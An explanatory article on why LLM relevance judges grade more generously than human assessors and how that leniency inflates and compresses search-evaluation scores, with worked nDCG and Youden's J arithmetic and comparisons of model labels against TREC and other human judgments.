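# Leniency and score inflation in LLM relevance judgments

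## Relevance judgments and the meaning of leniency

A relevance judgment is a grade for how well a document meets the need behind a search query. Researchers and search companies use these grades to compare search systems and to train them. People assigned nearly all of the grades until about 2023, when large language models (LLMs) became good enough to take over much of the work. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and many LLM judges grade more generously than people do. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which the query was "business architect role definition". The passage reads like the contents list of a careers page. It repeats the query and lists questions about what a business architect does, career paths and certifications, but answers none of them. Human assessors placed the passage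 on the "not relevant" side of the scale, while GPT-4 placed it on the "relevant" side. Later experiments confirmed that query words alone, like those repeated in this passage, can raise a grade.

### Test collections and the four grades

Search evaluation mostly relies on test collections. A test collection consists of documents, information needs (usually written as queries), and labels that record which documents are relevant to which needs (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*). The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. TREC distributes documents and queries, and research groups submit runs, each containing one system's ranked results for all the queries.

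Nobody can label every document for every query, so the organisers merge the top results from the submitted runs into a pool, and assessors label only the documents in it. Standard scoring treats unlabelled documents as not relevant. Even with pooling, Faggioli and colleagues report, 129 systems produced more than 86,000 documents to label for the 50 queries of one task at the eighth TREC. The labelling took over 700 assessor hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. When they relabelled a later TREC pool with GPT-3.5 in February 2023, they paid about one cent per label.

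Much of the research on LLM judges uses TREC's Deep Learning track, which ran from 2019 to 2023 and asked systems to find short passages. Its assessors used four grades:

- 0, irrelevant: there is no connection between passage and query.
- 1, related: the text appears to be on the subject but leaves the query unanswered.
- 2, highly relevant: the passage holds some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material.
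- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

The most important boundary is between grades 1 and 2. When TREC needs a yes-or-no label, it counts 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant, so an error across this boundary changes the label, while an error between 0 and 1 does not. A passage can be entirely on topic and still deserve a 1 if it doesn't contain an answer. One prompt in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) makes this distinction a practical test by asking the judge to imagine writing an answer to the query. The grade is at least 2 if the judge would use any of the information in the passage, and 1 if the passage is related but contains no answer. The business-architect passage fails this test because it contains nothing the judge could use.

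Search systems put many passages of this kind in a pool. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that past Deep Learning pools were 64% grade 0, 17% grade 1, 13% grade 2 and 6% grade 3, and that most pooled passages share words with the query, including many that assessors graded 0. A judge that reacts to shared words will have several chances to err for each passage that answers the question.

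### Scoring runs and measuring agreement

Labels become a score for a run through a formula. The Deep Learning track's main measure is nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the top ten results. For the top *k* results of one query, with *rel* standing for the label at each rank *i*:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

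IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering of the labelled documents for that query, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The logarithm makes a good result count for less the lower it ranks. Another common version of DCG replaces the label with 2^label − 1, which gives top grades more weight. A run's final score is its average over all queries.

Suppose a pool holds four passages with human labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a run ranks the passage labeled 1 first, the 2 second and the 0 third. Its DCG@3 is 1 + 1.26 + 0 = 2.26. The best ordering gives 4.76, so the run's nDCG@3 is 0.47. If an LLM judge raises the first passage's label from 1 to 3, the run's DCG rises to 4.26. The best possible DCG also rises, to 5.89, because the pool now appears to contain two perfect passages, and nDCG becomes 0.72. Dividing by the ideal DCG offsets part of the error, but the run still gains a quarter of the scale,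 even though its top passage is on topic without answering the query.

Kendall's tau is one of two statistics that describe how well one set of labels matches another. It compares the rankings of runs that the two sets produce. Tau is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.90 means that 5% of pairs are in opposite orders, which for 60 runs is about 89 pairs out of 1,770.

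Cohen's kappa compares individual labels and corrects for chance agreement. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is very common, since two people who both answer "not relevant" most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the maximum possible improvement over chance. In the relabelling by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and the human assessors agreed on the yes-or-no label for 70% of 10,828 passages from the 2021 track. Chance alone would have given 59%, so kappa is 11 points out of a possible 41, or 0.26.

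Kappa alone does not show whether a judge is lenient. In the same data, GPT-3.5 accepted 1,262 passages that the assessors had rejected and rejected 1,994 that they had accepted, so it was stricter than they were at that cutoff. Swapping the two numbers would make the model the more lenient rater but leave kappa unchanged, because the formula treats both raters alike. Kappa also ignores the size of an error. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it counts only exact matches, so on the four-grade scale a 3 in place of a 0 counts the same as a 1 in place of a 0.

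### How an LLM judge works

The most widely reused relevance judge is UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built to reproduce a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) had described the Bing method in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* without releasing software. They chose their model and prompt by how well the labels matched feedback from real searchers, and they warned that simple paraphrases of a prompt changed its performance in ways they could not predict.

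UMBRELA sends the model one query and one passage at a time. The prompt first states the four grades in nearly the words that TREC's assessors received, then restates them in a paragraph headed "Important Instruction". The query and passage come next, followed by instructions to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the content matches a likely intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, weigh these aspects and decide on a final whole-number score. The prompt asks for the score without any reasoning, and a program extracts the number from the reply. The prompt is "zero-shot", meaning it includes no graded examples. Upadhyay and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o with the temperature at 0, which makes the model pick its most probable output. Others have since used it with newer and smaller models. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reused the wording unchanged outside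 the GPT-4 family.

Under TREC's definitions, a passage's grade depends on whether it contains an answer. The "Important Instruction" restates the grades in terms of topic, reserving a 3 for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic" and giving a 1 to one that is somewhat related to it. The business-architect passage refers only to its topic, so it gets a 3 under a literal reading of the instruction, though it can get no more than a 1 under TREC's definitions. The instruction therefore blurs the distinction that leniency depends on, between being on topic and containing an answer. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test the instruction's effect separately, so how much it raises labels is an open question.

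UMBRELA's agreement with the human labels from the five Deep Learning years was a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37 on four grades, and 0.42 to 0.50 when the grades were reduced to yes or no. Kendall's tau for the ranking of runs was much higher, between 0.87 and 0.94. Tau can be high when kappa is low because a run's score averages over dozens of queries, and errors that affect all runs about equally have little effect on their order. The organisers of TREC 2024 then used the tool in their track on retrieval-augmented generation, where it ranked runs much as human assessors did, although the assessors were stricter.

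UMBRELA is a pointwise judge, meaning it scores each passage alone. A pairwise judge compares two passages for the same query and picks the better one. Pairwise judging needs no fixed standard for a score of 2, but it does not establish whether either passage is good enough, and the choice can depend on which passage comes first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, therefore showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped with the order. They count two results as the pairwise form of overrating: a tie where human labels show a clear difference, and a win for the worse passage in both orders. Such a win is plainly an error in the worse passage's favour. A tie is harder to interpret, because a model that tends to pick whichever passage comes first would produce the same ties without favouring the worse passage.

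### Overrating, leniency, inflation and compression

A judge overrates an item when it gives the item a higher label than the human reference does. A judge is lenient when it systematically overrates more than it underrates. Yu and colleagues measure both using the overrate ratio, which is the share of items the judge labels too high, and the mean bias, which is the average of the judge's label minus the human label. If a judge labels three of ten passages one grade too high and one passage one grade too low, its overrate ratio is 30% and its mean bias is +0.2.

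Score inflation is the rise in average scores that leniency causes, which makes systems look better than they would under human labels. Score compression is a reduction in the measured gap between better and worse outputs. The two often occur together but don't have to. Suppose one system returns passages worth a 2 and another returns passages worth a 1. A judge that added one grade to everything would inflate both averages and leave the gap between them intact. If the judge raised only the 1s to 2s, the gap would vanish, and the scores would no longer distinguish a system that answers questions from one that only stays on topic.

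Leniency can be hard to tell from random error because the relevance scale has a lowest grade. A judge can err only upwards on a passage with a human label of 0, and such passages make up about 64% of the pool. The average human label is 0.61. A judge that assigned grades at random in the same proportions as the human labels would overrate as often as it underrated, so its mean bias would be zero. A judge that assigned all four grades at random with equal probability would average 1.5, which is 0.89 of a grade too generous. A positive mean bias therefore shows that a judge is lenient but does not identify the cause. Yu and colleagues argue that the bias is systematic, on the grounds that all four models they tested were biased in the same direction on two collections and assigned wrong labels with nearly the same high probability as right ones. This is good evidence against random grading.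 It does not rule out a judge that assesses each passage competently but underestimates how rare real answers are.

Leniency may raise every run's score without changing the ranking, whereas favouring particular systems is a separate fault that changes the order. In an experiment recounted by Alaofi and colleagues in their 2026 article, Clarke and Dietz submitted a run to TREC that they had built with the same LLM that served as judge. The automatic evaluation ranked it 5th and the manual one 28th. Faggioli and colleagues had already named this danger circularity. If one model both ranks and grades the documents, the evaluation rewards agreement with that model. The two faults can still interact. If a judge is lenient mainly towards passages full of query words, systems that search by matching words will receive more of the unearned grades than others.

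### Whose standard

All of these definitions need a human reference, but people do not share one standard. Faggioli and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.52 between two sets of human judgments, and a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the system rankings that two such sets produced. One assessor's standard can also drift. Alaofi and colleagues describe how a person may call a document very relevant until a better one turns up, and then grade similar documents lower. An LLM judge that takes each passage separately does not drift in this way. Alaofi and colleagues also noted in 2024 that earlier studies had found human assessors responding to matching words, the same error as in the business-architect case.

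Sometimes the reference label is itself too high. Upadhyay and colleagues examined passages from the 2019 track that people had graded 3 and their tool had graded 0. One query asked about the daily life of Thai people, and the passage described the stripes on the Thai flag. They sided with the tool, which they had an interest in doing, but the passage does not seem to answer the query. An error count would still record the 0 as three grades too low, making the judge look stricter than it is. The choice of reference also affects whether a judge looks lenient. Thomas and colleagues tuned their judge to feedback from real searchers. A judge tuned this way could match those searchers perfectly and still measure as lenient against a NIST assessor with a stricter idea of what counts as an answer.

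## How leniency narrows measured differences

People who run an evaluation usually want to know which of two systems is better, and by how much. A lenient judge can leave the measured difference unchanged, shrink it, erase it or reverse it, depending on which outputs get undeserved credit.

A constant upward shift in grades does the least harm, since it leaves the gap between two systems' average grades unchanged. The gap in DCG is also unchanged as long as every run returns a full list, because each run gains the same amount at each rank. The gap in nDCG shrinks because the shift also raises the ideal DCG in the denominator, and it shrinks most on queries whose passages had low grades to begin with. Two runs that do well on different queries could therefore, in principle, swap places. A four-grade scale doesn't allow a true constant shift, since a passage that deserves a 3 can't go any higher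 and leniency can raise only the passages below it.

### Wrong acceptances at one rate for every system

The arithmetic is simplest when the judge only accepts or rejects each output. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. Suppose a fraction θ of a system's outputs is truly acceptable. The outputs that the judge accepts then consist of acceptable outputs and unacceptable ones that it should have rejected.

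$$\text{measured acceptance}=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

If the judge has the same error rates for systems A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the constant part and leaves

$$\text{measured gap}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result for LLM judges and describe the judge as a "linear filter". The multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing that equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

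A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would shrink a gap of ten percentage points between two systems' shares of acceptable outputs to 2.1. These rates are close to those that *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports for LLM judges of feedback on students' faulty programs. If 80% of system A's outputs and 70% of system B's are acceptable, the judge accepts 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 91.8% of A's outputs and 89.7% of B's.

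The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of outputs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the gap, which by itself would raise the requirement about 23-fold. Pass rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 75%, so the actual increase is smaller. Detecting the true gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 290 outputs per system, while detecting the measured gap takes about 2,980.

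The same calculation for other judges shows how much depends on the two error rates:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | A measured (true 0.80) | B measured (true 0.70) | Gap | Outputs needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 290 |
| Slightly lenient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 500 |
| Very lenient | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.021 | 2,980 |
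| Strict | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.484 | 0.426 | 0.058 | 1,150 |

The slightly lenient judge gets A's score right because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel at a true rate of 0.80, but it still loses a quarter of the gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect judge has a crossing point where these errors cancel. The raw score is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it. The very lenient judge's crossing point is about 0.95, so it overstates the scores of nearly all systems, and those of weaker systems the most.

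Even a fairly accurate judge can inflate scores. In *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018) simulated a search engine with 40% relevant results in its top ten and assessors with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. At those rates, the expected score is 48%. The conventional 95% confidence interval contained the true 40% in only 5% of 10,000 simulated experiments of 50 queries each.

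A judge can have high overall accuracy and still narrow the measured difference between systems. The very lenient judge gives the correct verdict on 82% of system A's outputs, because most of them are acceptable and it accepts nearly everything. Collot and colleagues describe a real choice between two judges of safety violations, using a test set with 8.3% violations. One judge was 90% accurate and the other 85%, but the less accurate one had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would preserve more of any difference between systems.

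All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed. Goldberg and colleagues extend the formula to the top *k* search results by assuming that accuracy doesn't depend on rank. That assumption is doubtful for a judge whose main weakness is on-topic passages without an answer, because such passages probably collect near the top of a ranking, where results count most.

### Grades piled at the top of the scale

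With graded labels, a gap can disappear because the scale has a maximum. *how pointwise evals fall apart* (2026), a blog post on search evaluation, gives an example with human raters and the query "Rambo". A rater sees *Rambo III* first and gives it 5 out of 5. The rater then sees *First Blood*, the original film, and also gives it a 5 because the scale goes no higher. A person might go back and lower the first grade, but an LLM judge that sees each item in a separate call cannot.

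Leniency can shrink the difference in nDCG between two runs. Suppose humans correctly grade three results 3, 2 and 1, and a lenient judge grades them 3, 3 and 2. A run that lists them in that order scores 1 under either set of grades. If another run swaps the first and third results, its nDCG@3 falls by 0.210 under the human grades but by only 0.085 under the lenient ones, about 40% as much. This is partly because the lenient grades put the swapped results one grade apart instead of two, which halves the loss in DCG from 1 to 0.5. They also raise the ideal DCG from 4.76 to 5.89, so the same loss in DCG lowers nDCG by less.

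Swapping the first and second results instead lowers the score by 0.078 under the human grades but doesn't change it under the lenient ones. If the judge gave all three results a 3, every ordering would score a perfect 1. Adding more queries can't fix this, because once two results of different quality share the top grade, the labels no longer distinguish them. In the accept-or-reject example, the gap was small, but a large enough sample would reveal it.

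### Error rates that differ between systems

The ranking can reverse only if the judge is more lenient towards one system than the other. In the earlier example, the very lenient judge accepted 75% of bad outputs from both systems and put A ahead, 91.8% to 89.7%. If it accepted 82% of B's bad outputs, the two would tie, and anything above that would put B first. A judge that accepted only 5% of A's bad outputs would have to accept 35% of B's before the order changed. Leniency makes a ranking fragile because it shrinks the measured gap so much that a modest bias towards one system can outweigh it.

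Goldberg and colleagues make the same point about human labels. When one assessor labels everything, the errors rescale all the scores without changing their order, but the order can change when assessors with different error rates label different runs. It can also change when one LLM judge labels every run, because the judge can have different error rates for different kinds of output, such as passages full of query words.

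In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) simulated assessor errors for TREC's Million Query track, which had a great many queries with few labels each. They altered existing labels to imitate several kinds of assessor, including an optimist who judges too many documents relevant, a pessimist who judges too few relevant, and others who are lazy or unenthusiastic. Averages remained reliable, but the errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems. Goldberg and colleagues report that the pessimist gave the best results overall, even though the scores were lower than with an optimist.

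Ordinary disagreement between assessors does much less damage to system rankings. TREC reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings based on different sets of human labels, so about 3% of system pairs change order. A lenient LLM judge more closely resembles the simulated assessors, which made large errors in a consistent pattern, than these human assessors, who disagreed about individual documents.

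Pessimistic judges probably have an advantage because relevant documents are rare. In the Deep Learning pools, 19 passages in 100 count as relevant. Wrongly accepting a tenth of the irrelevant ones therefore adds about eight false positives, while wrongly rejecting a tenth of the relevant ones loses only about two.

This advantage may not carry over to other tasks. In the error model, a drop of 0.1 in either sensitivity or specificity shrinks the gap equally, so the two errors can differ only in their effect on sampling noise. If two systems have true rates of 0.20 and 0.10, detecting the gap takes about 55% more outputs with the lenient error than with the strict one. At true rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the strict error requires about 26% more outputs than the lenient one. The 2010 result is therefore a good reason to prefer strict labels for document pools, but a weak reason to prefer them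 when most of the answers being judged are acceptable.

### How small a difference a judge can resolve

A narrowed gap between systems matters only relative to the noise in their scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured that noise in about 350,000 LLM judgments. Nine judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) responding to questions from three established chat benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A slightly different group of systems answered a fourth set of questions, which Anand had selected because systems' scores on it varied widely. Anand then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from systems, questions, judges and their combinations.

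A judge that is equally generous to every system does no harm in this analysis, because subtracting one system's score from another's cancels the generosity. The harmful component is the interaction between system and judge: how far a judge favours particular systems, compared with other judges. Asking more questions averages out the luck of the draw among questions, but it leaves this component untouched. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability therefore cannot exceed

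$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance of the interaction. Reliability here means how consistently the scores separate systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

| Question set | Variation due to systems, all | Variation due to systems, frontier only | Reliability limit, nine judges | Reliability limit, six current judges |
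|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Selected by Anand | 16.6% | 1.9% | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The nine-judge figures are too pessimistic for most purposes because that panel included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. Anand's main result uses only the six current judges, and with them three of the four sets pass 0.8 and MT-Bench falls just short.

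A more worrying problem is how large a difference must be to be detectable. With a single judge drawn from the nine-judge panel and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the smallest difference distinguishable from noise is between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the five-point range. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers and found a median of 0.28 points. All 17 that used MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark's threshold.

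Score compression can make these thresholds look better than they are. With 30 questions and one judge, the threshold is 0.63 points on MT-Bench and 1.24 on Anand's own set. MT-Bench's threshold is nevertheless larger relative to the spread between systems, because average scores on MT-Bench span only 1.09 points from the worst system to the best, against 2.63 on the other set. A judge that squeezed all its scores into a narrow band would have small errors in points but would be no better at telling systems apart.

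Frontier systems are even harder to compare. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variation due to differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected questions and from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard kept most of its ability to separate them. Given two adjacent systems in the true top ten, a single judge would rank the worse one higher 45–49% of the time, and three judges would hardly do better. But adjacent systems differ by only about a hundredth of a point on average, so many of these mistakes would make no difference to a user.

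Leniency may contribute to the low resolution, but the study can't establish how much. It has no human grades for these answers, and scores will also bunch together if the systems are equally good or the questions are too easy. Human raters wouldn't necessarily distinguish the systems any better. On an older set of article summaries, the judge-specific component was 0.07 to 0.13 of the between-system variance for LLMs and 0.34 for human experts.

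Scoring each answer alone accounts for much of the problem. When Anand had four judges choose between a system's answer and a fixed baseline model's, the reliability limit rose to 0.986. This introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On the article summaries, using more judges and more articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Adding judges that all overlook the same fault makes the result more repeatable but not more accurate.

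### The knowledge-ceiling conjecture

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz suggests why the best systems might be especially hard to separate. A judge can distinguish systems only on qualities that it knows enough to recognise as relevant. As systems get better at supplying those qualities, the judge becomes less able to tell them apart, even if people still could. Dietz suggests that this limit could be a cause of leniency and the compression that follows, but the short position paper reports no experiment testing this conjecture.

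The error model shows how leniency could narrow measured differences. Suppose a system fails on 30% of questions, and the judge can detect the failure on 20% but not on the other 10%. The judge accepts every good answer, so it reports an 80% success rate when the true rate is 70%. The developers then fix all the detectable failures. The true rate rises to 90% and the reported rate to 100%, while the judge's specificity on this system falls from two-thirds to zero, even though the judge hasn't changed. A rival system that also fixed half of the hidden failures would be five points better but get the same score. A judge validated on older systems could therefore be much too lenient on newer ones.

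System builders have good reason to use an LLM judge inside their systems. Dietz notes that reordering search results with UMBRELA improved several systems' nDCG@10 under human labels. But this use also creates the circularity that Faggioli and colleagues warned about. The knowledge ceiling is a separate limit. In Dietz's account, it would apply even if the system and the judge shared no model or design, because it depends only on what the judge fails to detect.

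Dietz proposes testing the idea by studying how well a judge separates better systems from the best ones after developers have improved them with LLM-judge components. The test would need new human labels that separate those systems, because a judge is right to give equal scores if the systems are equally good. Anand's frontier comparison doesn't settle the question, because differences between systems would account for a smaller share of the variation among closely matched models even with a perfect judge.

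The ceiling need not be fixed. A stronger model may recognise faults an earlier one missed, and people can give a judge information it lacks, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain. Dietz recommends such human-made material as a safeguard, provided a model could not have guessed it from the query, but concedes that people find it increasingly difficult to produce.

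## LLM labels compared with human labels

The most direct way to measure an LLM judge's error rates is to have it grade passages that people have already graded and compare the two sets of labels. In most such comparisons, the judge overrates passages more often than it underrates them. The difference varies widely with the model, the prompt and the collection, and some judges are stricter than people.

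### Four small models on the Deep Learning passages

Yu and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. They used variations of the UMBRELA prompt to ask each model for a yes-or-no label and, separately, a grade from 0 to 3. Each cell below gives the yes-or-no result first and the four-grade result second.

| Model and year | Overrated | Underrated | Mean bias | Cohen's kappa |
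|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 2019 | 38% / 62% | 4% / 8% | +0.34 / +0.74 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2019 | 19% / 50% | 11% / 12% | +0.08 / +0.56 | 0.30 / 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 2019 | 22% / 54% | 7% / 10% | +0.14 / +0.56 | 0.37 / 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2019 | 21% / 47% | 6% / 10% | +0.15 / +0.46 | 0.42 / 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2020 | 45% / 67% | 2% / 5% | +0.43 / +0.90 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2020 | 19% / 51% | 6% / 8% | +0.12 / +0.69 | 0.27 / 0.15 |
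| Mistral 7B, 2020 | 22% / 55% | 4% / 7% | +0.18 / +0.65 | 0.29 / 0.14 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2020 | 23% / 45% | 3% / 7% | +0.21 / +0.52 | 0.34 / 0.24 |

Every model overrated passages more than it underrated them, on both collections and both scales. Agreement on the exact grade was poor. Gemma matched the human grade on only 28% of the 2020 passages, whereas a judge that gave every passage a 0 would match about 64% of a typical Deep Learning pool.

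The mean bias indicates how large the errors were. Qwen overrated 47% of the 2019 passages and underrated 10%. If every error had been one grade, its mean bias would have been +0.37. It was +0.46, so Qwen overrated some passages by more than one grade. If each underrating was one grade, the average overrating was about 1.2 to 1.5 grades, depending on the model and year. This estimate fits Yu and colleagues' breakdown by grade, in which the models often gave a 1 or a 2 to passages that people had graded 0, but rarely gave them a 3.

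Of these two errors, only raising a grade to 2 changes the yes-or-no label. Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they converted four-grade labels to yes or no than when they asked for yes or no directly. This is probably because the four-grade scale has a grade for passages that are on topic but contain no answer, while with a yes-or-no question the judge must either accept or reject them.

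### Why a "not relevant" label is easier to trust

Larger models showed the same tendency in 2024, with some exceptions. Alaofi and colleagues took 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks, each ranked in the top ten by at least one of seven search systems. Human assessors had labeled 33% of them relevant. Alaofi and colleagues published detailed results for five of the stronger models with three prompts each, and 13 of the 15 combinations labeled more than 33% relevant. The basic prompt below contains little more than TREC's grade definitions, and the explanation prompt also asks the model to justify its grade.

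| Judge and prompt | Passages called relevant | "Relevant" labels that were correct | "Not relevant" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+, basic | 84% | 39% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B, basic | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus, basic | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4, basic | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4, explanation | 31% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 32% | 69% | 84% |

Command-R+ shows why a lenient judge's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. It accepted 84% of the passages, but only 33% were relevant. Even if it had accepted every relevant passage, at most 39% of its acceptances (33 of every 84) could have been correct, and its actual figure was 39%. It rejected only the most clearly irrelevant passages, so its rejections were nearly always right.

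GPT-4o accepted almost the same share of passages as people did because its errors nearly cancelled out. It wrongly accepted about 10% of the sample and wrongly rejected about 11%. Although it was not lenient overall, its "not relevant" labels were more reliable than its "relevant" labels, because two-thirds of the passages were not relevant to begin with. Someone labelling at random would be right 67% of the time when answering "not relevant" and 33% when answering "relevant". Leniency widens this gap but isn't its only cause.

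GPT-4 accepted 53% of passages with the basic prompt and 31% when it also had to explain its grade. Claude 3 Opus accepted half of the passages even with the explanation prompt. Leniency therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and asking for an explanation does not prevent it in every model.

### A balanced sample and other kinds of document

When most passages in a pool should be graded 0, even careless grading produces more grades that are too high than too low. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) removed this imbalance by drawing 500 query-passage pairs at each human grade from each of the 2019 and 2020 tracks, 4,000 pairs in all. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro label the pairs with UMBRELA's prompt. Random grading would have reproduced the even split. Gemini gave too few 0s because it labelled many non-relevant passages as partly relevant,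 but it did not give too many 3s.

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models, and random guessing can't explain it. But a judge that avoids both ends of the scale could also give fewer 0s without giving more 3s. The balanced sample is therefore good evidence of leniency towards non-relevant passages and weaker evidence of a general upward shift. A larger model also didn't always agree better with the human labels. On all the human-labelled passages from 2019, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash had a four-grade kappa of 0.27 against 0.20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both had a yes-or-no kappa of 0.46.

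Some LLM judges are too strict. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had LLMs judge whole Wikipedia articles for 120 queries, each with a written description of what the searcher wanted. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90–94% of the relevant articles but also about 70% of the non-relevant articles near the top of the search rankings. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini accepted only 17–22% of those non-relevant articles but missed 28–43% of the relevant ones. On these figures, Youden's J, the share of a true gap between systems that remains after the judge's errors, is 0.20 to 0.23 for Llama and 0.37 to 0.52 for the two GPT models, so the stricter judges would preserve roughly twice as much of the gap.

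The human labeling standard may explain part of this strictness. In Saha and colleagues' collection, an article counts as relevant if assessors highlighted any text in it, so a model that judges the article as a whole could reject one with only a few useful sentences. Saha and colleagues also found that the models had trouble picking out short relevant passages in long articles.

LLMs were also lenient when grading Brazilian legal documents. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro et al., 2026), four auditors from the Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). Three models then graded the same pairs with two prompts, the second of which asked for a short justification before the grade. All six combinations of model and prompt gave fewer 0s than any auditor did. Relative to the auditors' average grade, the mean bias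 with the first and second prompts was +0.08 and +0.18 for DeepSeek-V3.2, +0.47 and +0.45 for GPT-5 mini, and +0.47 and +0.52 for Sabiazinho-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese. Asking for a justification made little difference here.

The same judge can look lenient on one collection and strict on another. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model that takes text but returns only structured decisions, such as a choice among grades. On the auditors' 812 pairs, Jev overrated 35% and underrated 10%. On 8,205 pairs from a collection of legislative proposals, also graded from 0 to 2 by experts, it overrated 15% and underrated 20%.

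Much of this reversal comes from the mix of grades. Experts gave the top grade to 19% of the pairs in the auditors' collection and 34% in the legislative collection, and a judge can err only downwards on those pairs. Jev lowered about 40% of them in both collections. If the legislative collection had had the auditors' mix of grades, and Jev had made errors at the same rate within each grade, Jev would have overrated 19% of the pairs and underrated 14%, and so counted as lenient on both collections. The collections would still differ, because Jev raised 45% of the irrelevant documents in the auditors' collection and only 26% in the legislative one. A mean bias from one collection is therefore a poor guide to the bias in another with a different mix of grades, while error rates for each human grade are easier to carry over.

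### Recent frontier models

*PrionNER* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 on a simpler task, screening 3,138 medical abstracts for a dataset on prion diseases. The researchers checked 1,383 abstracts by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had accepted 113 unrelated ones and missed 17 related ones. These numbers exaggerate the imbalance, because they checked a larger share of the accepted abstracts than of the rejected ones. Applying the two error rates to all the abstracts gives about 170 wrong acceptances and 60 misses, which lowers the ratio from almost seven to one to nearly three to one. GPT-5.4's sensitivity would then be about 95% and its specificity about 91%. This is mild leniency in judging whether a text belongs to a subject, which is a different task from judging whether it answers a question.

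In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 grade passages from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. The average human grade was 0.79. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.03 when it answered immediately and 1.23 when it reasoned first, so reasoning nearly doubled the gap. Much of the excess came from passages that people had graded 0 and the model graded 1. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, also gave higher grades with reasoning.

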